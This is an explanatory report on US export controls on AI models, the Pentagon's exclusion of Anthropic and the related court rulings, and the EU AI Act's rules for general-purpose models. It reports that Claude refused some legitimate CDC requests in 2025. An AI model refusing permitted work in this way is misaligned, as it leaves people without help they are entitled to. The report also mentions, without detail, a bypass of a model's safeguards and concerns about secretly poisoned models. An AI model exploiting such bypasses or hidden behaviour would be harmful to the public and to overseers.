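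The chip part of the rule put countries into three tiers and limited how much computing power many of them could buy. The other part was the first American export control on model weights. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that a company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations, whatever the destination. Officials would have presumed approval for 18 allies and partners, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). They would have presumed denial for everyone else.

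The rule had three main exemptions:

1. **Open-weight models.** The control did not apply to weights that the developer had published, since a licence is of little use once anyone can download the model.
2. **Closed models below the best open one.** A closed model was exempt if its training had used less compute than the largest open-weight model. If Meta had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, its rivals could have exported the weights of any smaller closed model.
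3. **Closed models based on open ones.** A company could take published weights and train them further in private, as long as the extra training stayed below 10^25 operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher.

Under the second exemption, a developer could lift the control on its competitors' smaller closed models by publishing a large model. This makes sense if compute is a good measure of capability, because a foreign buyer could download the open model instead. But when a smaller closed model is more capable than the open one, the exemption lets foreign buyers obtain a better model than the one they could download.

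In January 2025, the bureau believed that no existing model met the conditions, but it expected some to do so soon. Because thieves would not apply for licences, the control would mainly have affected companies that wanted to store or share weights abroad. A customer in Brazil who used a closed model through a website would not have needed a licence, because they never received the weights.

Industry objected mostly to the chip limits. Ned Finkle, a vice president at Nvidia, said the rule would do nothing for American security and would restrict technology already found in gaming PCs. Nvidia stood to lose sales, but the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents many software companies, also worried that foreign customers would turn away from US technology.

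The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would drop the rule, two days before most of its requirements would have started. The bureau said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. These are reasonable complaints about the chip limits but poor reasons to abandon the control on weights, which would have affected only a handful of companies.

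The announcement was a press release and did not change the regulations. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, describes it as a promise not to enforce the rule and a plan to rescind it later. The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the November 2026 chip rule removed it along with the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Commerce's regulations therefore still contained a control on model weights, which it had promised not to use, when it decided in June 2026 to restrict Anthropic's models.

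### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong protections against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer protections and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. The department did not publish it, but Bloomberg obtained a copy and quoted it in a report that News Times reprinted as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under the letter, Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. In it, Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no reason for the restriction.

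Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and also covered the company's foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers that night. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Billing and internet addresses can suggest where someone is but don't show citizenship, and one wrong guess could have broken the law.

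The shutdown also affected businesses that had built the models into their own products. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to look for any internal tool that might send a foreign employee's request to one of the models without the employee knowing.

The accounts of what led to the letter differ:

- **Anthropic** says that the government acted on a report of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, which came from researchers at Amazon. In its view the bypass was narrow and exposed nothing that other public models could not already do. On 12 June it said that officials had given it only verbal evidence.
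- **Officials** describe a more serious problem. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.
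- **Press reports** add details that neither side has confirmed. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House, which Kessler would neither confirm nor deny. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions a possible fear that a group linked to China would use the bypass to reach Mythos, but warns that this comes from anonymous sources.

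The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, according to Axios, which saw the second letter (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He kept the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

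The Next Web reports that Anthropic made three promises in exchange: to find and fix security risks, to work on standards for later models, and to tell the government about malicious use. Anthropic itself gives a longer list and does not call the promises conditions. It offered the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick notice of serious bypasses, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry standard.

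Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as basing the withdrawal on the bureau's evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong people. Breaking the promises seems to carry no penalty, but Anthropic knows that Lutnick could send another letter.

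### Is using a model an export?

Export law has covered software and technical data for decades, so its application to Anthropic's foreign customers depends on what Anthropic gives them. Model weights are the easiest case because they are technology in the ordinary sense, and an Anthropic employee from abroad who handles them may well receive a deemed export. Customers, however, send questions to Anthropic's computers and get answers back without ever receiving the weights.

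Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that such access is probably not an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and the bureau said in 2016 that potential access does not count. Giving a foreign national in the United States object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, is not a deemed export under the regulations either, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. A chatbot's user sees even less of the underlying technology than someone who has the object code. The bureau's old advice on cloud computing also supports this conclusion.

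The government's best reply is that customers could copy a model through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training a new model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of copying its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of what a model can do, access looks more like a slow transfer of the technology. But that would be a reason to restrict customers who send suspicious numbers of questions, and the letter also covered foreign users who posed no such risk, such as a student asking a single question.

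Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that a model's answer could count as technology under the regulations, which define the term as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, if it explained how to build a cyberweapon. This argument is more convincing because the customer does receive the answer. But it would justify controlling only dangerous answers, and the letter restricted the models as a whole. To defend a complete ban on this basis, the government would need to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block those answers.

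The provisions cited in the letter give the government little support. One covers only military intelligence and certain countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to people from all countries. The other lets the government place temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It fits better, but it applies only to exports, so the government would still have to show that access counts as an export.

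No court has settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that it had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that the company dropped the case after access returned. Congress exempted decisions under the Act from the usual court review of agency actions, so a future challenger would have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

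The Commerce Department therefore had a good claim to authority over the weights but a weak one over ordinary customers, who were nearly everyone affected. Anthropic complied anyway. To challenge such an order in court, a company must either risk prosecution or turn off its best product while it waits for a ruling.

### Did officials single out Anthropic?

No other developer is known to have received such a letter, and Rozenshtein wrote at the time that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over the terms on which the military could use its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the letter, writing that it showed why the Pentagon had been right to remove the company. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Sacks had earlier called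 Anthropic "woke" and "leftist".

Other facts make a vendetta less likely. Amazon, which reported the bypass, was a major investor in Anthropic and had little to gain from a shutdown. Sacks said he hoped that Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable would return as soon as possible (InfoQ, 2026), and the controls lasted less than three weeks. Later that month, officials also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, though they did not order it to, as they had with Anthropic.

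If Anthropic refused an earlier request, as Sacks says, that would explain most of the difference. Anthropic's statement of 12 June does not mention such a request, and nobody has published the exchange. Anthropic had also warned for months that Mythos was dangerous. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, told his followers that a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

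Hostility towards the company probably made officials quicker to act and less willing to accept its explanations. The treatment of OpenAI suggests that they were also worried about the capability, and the evidence does not show that they invented the security concern.

### How strong was the security case?

The government had some reason to worry. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 can find and exploit software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled people. Only the safeguards kept those abilities from Fable 5's users, and officials could not be sure within a few days that a bypass that worked once would stay narrow. They may also have had intelligence they could not share. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis (2026) accepts that the order may have reflected a legitimate concern but leaves open the possibility that it was disproportionate.

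The public evidence favours Anthropic, however. The company reports that several less capable models could find every weakness listed in Amazon's report, and that all the models it tested could produce the one demonstration of an attack. These included Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model that American export controls could not withdraw. Anthropic also says that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is awkward for Kessler, who named CAISI when a member of Congress asked who had assessed the risks. Both claims come from Anthropic, though, and CAISI has not published its findings.

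Nationality was also a strange basis for the restriction. An American criminal could use a bypass just as well as a foreign one, and the letter would have allowed him to keep using Fable 5. It also barred Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have helped repair the safeguards. The restriction protected the public from a bypass only because Anthropic could not distinguish foreign users from Americans and shut the models down for everyone.

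The shutdown also harmed security, because defenders lost a tool for finding weaknesses before attackers did. InfoQ reports that Mythos had found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, pointed out that the government was willing to sell advanced chips to China while cutting off users in Britain.

Officials and developers also had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker needs to use it, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first point. A government would not want a developer to score its own failures, but it should ask how much a bypass adds to existing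 tools before withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people.

### No general rule on access to models

Commerce has not followed the letter with a general rule on who may use an American model. The November rule covers chips and removed the only control on weights. It affects models indirectly in one situation. Holland & Knight explains that a foreign data centre may need a licence if one of its customers, even a non-Chinese one, trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A developer that serves Chinese companies from foreign data centres could therefore lose access to new chips there, but the rule does not stop those companies from using models that run in the United States.

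Kessler told Congress that he expected more rules on frontier releases and pointed to the voluntary review in Trump's June order as the current framework. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies instead of public rules that apply equally to all.

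## Government purchasing and the exclusion of Anthropic

When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company was already in court with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, and the Pentagon responded by excluding the company from its supply chain. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results on the exclusion, each under a different statute.

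### How a buyer can regulate

A government can influence its suppliers through contract terms, eligibility rules and exclusion. Contract terms specify what a product must do and how the buyer may use it. In April 2025, for example, the White House budget office told agencies to bar AI suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent.

Eligibility rules determine who may sell to the government. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon cleared it for Top Secret projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judgment in one of the company's two lawsuits. Anthropic also needed approval to handle sensitive unclassified data in the cloud, which it received in June 2025.

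Exclusion is the harshest of these powers. An agency that wants to bar a contractor from federal work must normally explain why and hear the contractor's response. Congress lets agencies skip some of those steps when protecting the supply chain from security threats.

### The order on ideological neutrality

President Trump used contract terms to influence what AI models tell their users. On 23 July 2025 he signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. Models should answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty ("truth-seeking"), and they should not favour "ideological dogmas" ("ideological neutrality"). The order's main example of such a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless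 the user asks for them or can easily see them.

New contracts must require the supplier to follow both principles. If a supplier breaks them and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the supplier for taking the system out of service. The budget office issued detailed guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. A supplier can meet much of that guidance by handing over documents, such as its usage policy and a description of the model, and can usually keep its model weights private.

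The order does not restrict what a company sells to other customers, but its terms could still affect the model everyone else uses, because training a separate one for the government is expensive. Neutrality is also hard to measure, since two officials could easily disagree about whether a model's answer on immigration is neutral. The supplier would bear the consequences if the stricter official prevailed.

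### The Pentagon contracts of July 2025

Nine days before Trump signed that order, the Pentagon announced AI contracts with Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI had received one of the same size in June. The Pentagon did not promise to spend the full amount.

Anthropic's agreement was for two years. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, since March 2025. In August 2025 Anthropic also agreed to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of the federal government.

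Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision.

Anthropic gave a different reason for each restriction. It said that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. On weapons, it said that Claude was not reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could kill people. The reliability problem could disappear as models improve, but the gap in surveillance law would remain until Congress changed the law.

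Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions. If the Pentagon had broken them, Anthropic could have complained or sued, but only if it had found out.

### From contract talks to a ban

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two.

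Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated with Emil Michael, the undersecretary who later became a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. Michael says that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic told him officials who needed an exception to a restriction would have to call the company in real time. If so, the Pentagon had good reason to object, since a commander under attack may have only minutes to decide. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit "any lawful use".

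Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, under which Biden had imposed the reporting duty, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Claude as a danger to the military and the other as essential to it.

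Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline passed, Trump posted an instruction to every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on social media that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

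The following week, Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, relying on two separate statutes. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. Some accounts therefore date the designation to February, when it was announced, and others to March, when Hegseth signed the determination.

The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The California judgment dates his memo to 5 March, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the D.C. Circuit's opinion, gives 6 March.

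Civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had already cut off Claude in response to Trump's post, and the agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons had told its teams to pause work that used Claude. Michael was still trying to reach a deal. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

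### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth said that other AI suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. That month, xAI agreed to let the military use its Grok models on classified systems for all lawful purposes.

OpenAI announced its own classified deal hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. Its contract also permits all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it kept limits against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The weapons limit applies where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI also said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety systems and involve staff with security clearances. In early March, after public criticism, it added a term against intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

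Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in April allowing its AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose". Under the reported text, the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful military decisions.

In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the safety arrangements in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He had an obvious interest in criticizing a rival. Still, OpenAI's limit on weapons would weaken if the Pentagon relaxed its own policy, while Anthropic's two limits would have applied even if the law permitted the uses they prohibited.

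### The two statutes

Hegseth used two laws that sound similar but differ in important ways. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code dates from a 2010 defence bill, passed when Congress was worried about attacks on military computer systems. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Secretary of Defense and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force | The head of any executive agency |
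| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct it covers | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Systems it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence or weapons | Government information technology more broadly |
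| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it in advance | Notice and a chance to respond, which the agency may postpone in an urgent case |
| Whom it binds | The supplier, and contractors who provide technology for those systems | The supplier, and contractors in the government work that the order covers |
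| Where a supplier can challenge it | Federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | The court set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The court upheld the exclusion on 25 September 2026 |

Neither statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic. Under that ban, a company that sewed uniforms for the Army could not have used Claude to write its advertisements. The government conceded in court that it had no statutory basis for this part of his announcement.

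### Judge Lin's judgment

Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March 2026 over the social media directives and the designation under section 3252. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked them on 26 March and issued a final judgment on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and violated the statute.

She mainly found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic first had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without them. It argued that the refusal to change the contract was enough to create the risk, and that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without any punishment.

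Lin rejected that defence. The two restrictions had been in place for about two years, and the government had no record of a supply-chain concern about Anthropic before March. Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael said in his memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The timing alone would fit either explanation, since Amodei refused the contract and criticised the Pentagon in the same statement. The memo is much harder for the government to explain, because Michael gave Anthropic's behaviour in the press as a reason for the designation.

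Lin held that a company deserves notice and a chance to reply when the government both damages its reputation and takes away its right to compete for contracts. A reply could have corrected a basic technical mistake in the memo, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before anyone uses it.

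By the time of the judgment, the government had dropped its claim about interference during operations and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of its model. No test can rule out hidden behaviour in a large model, but the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models in this respect. The government's case therefore depended on whether it could trust the company.

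Lin also held that section 3252 covers hidden attacks by adversaries, not Anthropic's openly stated contract terms. The Pentagon had not followed the required procedure either. Hegseth's letters to Congress omitted the discussion of less intrusive measures that the statute requires. Pentagon rules also called for a risk assessment from the undersecretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, provided it instead.

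The Pentagon remains free to stop buying Claude. Lin objected to punishment that went beyond that choice, including Trump's instruction to agencies with no role in national security. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The D.C. Circuit's judgment

Anthropic challenged the use of section 4713 in the D.C. Circuit. Three judges refused in April to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the same judges ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him.

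The case depended on the meaning of "otherwise manipulate". Anthropic argued that because the phrase follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", it should cover only similarly hostile conduct. The majority disagreed. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical article from a technology trade association, the judges took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, whatever the reason.

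On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic meant well, but held that the law applies to a supplier's conduct regardless of motive. The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would use training to block tasks that the military considered necessary and within its contract.

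The majority also relied on past refusals, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In the best documented case, Claude refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. This shows that a model's built-in limits can interfere with legitimate government work. But it is weak evidence about the military's version, because the agency used the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

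The court also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It excused the lack of advance notice as a matter of urgency, because war against Iran began within days of the dispute. It accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and suffered harm, but found "no causal connection" between the two, since the Pentagon had acted after contract talks failed. That finding is hard to reconcile with Michael's memo. The urgency is also doubtful, because the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude and, according to a CNBC report, used it to support operations in Iran.

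The judgment did not overturn Lin's, because the two statutes use different words. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* notes that the older law requires "an adversary", while the newer one requires only "any person". That difference could explain why the courts read supply-chain risk differently, but not why they disagreed about retaliation.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

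Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought Congress had written the 2018 law to stop "nefarious actors" who deceive the government. According to CCIA, she used the majority's methods of interpretation and the law's legislative history. Under the majority's definition, she wrote, a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon thinks unreasonable becomes a certain source of manipulation.

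The majority reasonably argues from the text that Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one of the listed actions, which suggests that it did not mean the word to apply to all of them. But Henderson's reading makes better sense of the law as a whole, because a supplier that announces its limits before the sale has hidden nothing, and the government can protect itself by buying from someone else. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

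### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October 2026 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. It also argued that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with earlier cases and with Lin's judgment. Anthropic repeated its claim that the Pentagon had punished it for its public statements on AI safety.

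According to Foretek (2026), the government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question important enough for the full court. This position is surprising, given that the ruling lets agencies exclude a well-meaning supplier. The government can argue that the majority was interpreting one statute and applying it to unusual facts, and that full appeals courts rarely rehear cases.

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing. He notes that it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when he wrote on 20 November, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

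### What contractors must do now

The exclusion under section 4713 remains in force, but it applies only to work for the Pentagon. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says that contractors whose contracts include the relevant clauses may have to identify and report where they use Anthropic's products in government work, and stop using them if the Pentagon tells them to. Whether the clauses cover office tasks such as payroll depends on the contract.

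This can be difficult because Claude is built into many other companies' software. A contractor that has never bought anything from Anthropic may still use Claude through a programming tool or customer service system. National Law Review advises contractors to look for such indirect uses and check carefully what they certify to customers.

### What the case means for other developers

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could apply to every frontier developer. They all train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a biological weapon, and the majority's definition of manipulation covers this training. OpenAI's Pentagon deal may fit the definition even better than Anthropic's contract did, since OpenAI says it runs its own safety systems around the model. An agency would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would work, but the majority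 deferred heavily to Hegseth on both points.

The ruling matters beyond the Pentagon because the head of any executive agency can use section 4713. It also matters to companies outside AI. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, for example, asks whether a cloud company would become a supply-chain risk by warning the government that it will cut off service over unpaid bills.

If Anthropic's reading prevails, an agency would need evidence of hostile or deceptive conduct before it could exclude a supplier this way. Developers could then negotiate limits openly without risking a security designation. The Pentagon could still require "any lawful use" in its own contracts and reject companies that refused, but it would still worry that a restricted model could reach it inside another contractor's product. Lin replied that ordinary purchasing rules already deal with risky subcontractors, though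 these usually involve more procedure and would probably take longer.

Michael defended the exclusion on CNBC on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms prohibit weapons development and battlefield management. He argued that this made the company a risk because weapons developers are part of the military's supply chain. The prohibitions he described go well beyond the two restrictions that the courts describe. Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms do prohibit weapons development, so Michael may have meant those.

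Despite the exclusion, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public, a record for a stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The company had told Lin's court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but her injunction blocked the broadest of them from March. A smaller developer that depended on defence contracts would find it much harder to refuse the Pentagon's terms and wait for the courts.

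## The European Union's AI Act and its enforcement

The European Union's AI Act has a chapter specifically on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. The US government, by contrast, has mostly reached AI developers through laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as defence production, exports and purchasing. The EU chapter's duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent developers many questions but had not fined anyone or restricted a model.

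### How general-purpose models came into the Act

The Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, regulated AI by its use. Software that sorts job applications would face strict rules, and a spam filter almost none. This approach did not suit a model like GPT-4, which could do both jobs. Teichmann, in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, describes the accountability problem that arises when one company makes a model and others adapt it for tasks from coding to medical advice. If every duty fell on the company selling the final product, a small software firm would be responsible for a model it could not inspect.

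In June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament voted to impose duties on developers of models like the one behind it. Parliament still had to agree a text with the member states, and that November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules on the models themselves. They wanted the Act to regulate applications, because they thought the risk came from how people used AI. Under their proposal, developers would publish a standard description of each model and follow a code of conduct, with no penalties at first.

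Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg both hoped to compete with OpenAI. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become an adviser to Mistral, campaigned against the rules. The three governments had reason to worry that the fixed costs of compliance would hurt a start-up more than Google. But their plan would have left most of the legal burden on companies that bought the models, and Europe had far more of these than it had model developers.

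Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December 2023. Every general-purpose model would need documentation and a copyright policy, but only the most capable would face safety duties. Developers could show compliance by following a code of practice, which preserved part of what the three governments had asked for. President Macron complained a few days later that Europe was regulating things it would no longer produce or invent, but France accepted the text in February 2024. Later that month, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which weakened the argument that lighter rules would protect an independent European champion.

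### Duties on every general-purpose model

The Act puts its duties on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The provider can be based anywhere. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable*.

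Article 53 contains four duties:

1. **Technical documentation.** The provider records how it trained and tested the model, and gives the record to the Commission's AI Office on request.
2. **Information for other companies.** Businesses that build on the model must be able to learn what it can and cannot do.
3. **A copyright policy.** EU law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for data mining, unless the owner has opted out. The policy must explain how the provider finds and respects those opt-outs.
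4. **A public summary of the training content.** The provider fills in a Commission template on its types of data, where they came from and how it collected them.

WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template For Public Disclosure Of AI Training Data* (2025) adds that a provider that keeps training a model after release must update its public summary of training data every six months, or sooner after a material change. The summary does not list every work, so an author could learn that a developer had collected text from a particular website and still not know whether it had used her book.

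Providers of models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties if the models do not carry systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary. A company that substantially modifies someone else's model also becomes a provider, but it has to report only on the data it used for the modification.

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance with the AI Act, according to Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which reproduces a Commission text.

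### Models with systemic risk

A model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, so notification can be due before training has finished.

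*Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the provider may argue that its model is harmless despite its size. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, based on criteria such as its benchmark results, its training data and how many people and businesses use it. This addresses the main weakness of compute thresholds, which is that they can miss capable or widely used models. Training the base model for DeepSeek's R1 took only about a third of the EU threshold, but the Commission could have cited R1's test scores and popularity as grounds for designating it. The Commission can also change the threshold.

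Article 55 gives providers of these models four additional duties. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. They must assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and they must protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attackers. These duties also apply to models released under an open licence.

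The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the dangers that providers must address, including chemical, biological or nuclear disasters, hacking, models that escape human control, manipulation of people and violations of fundamental rights. The list is much broader than the June 2026 US order, which focuses on cyber risks.

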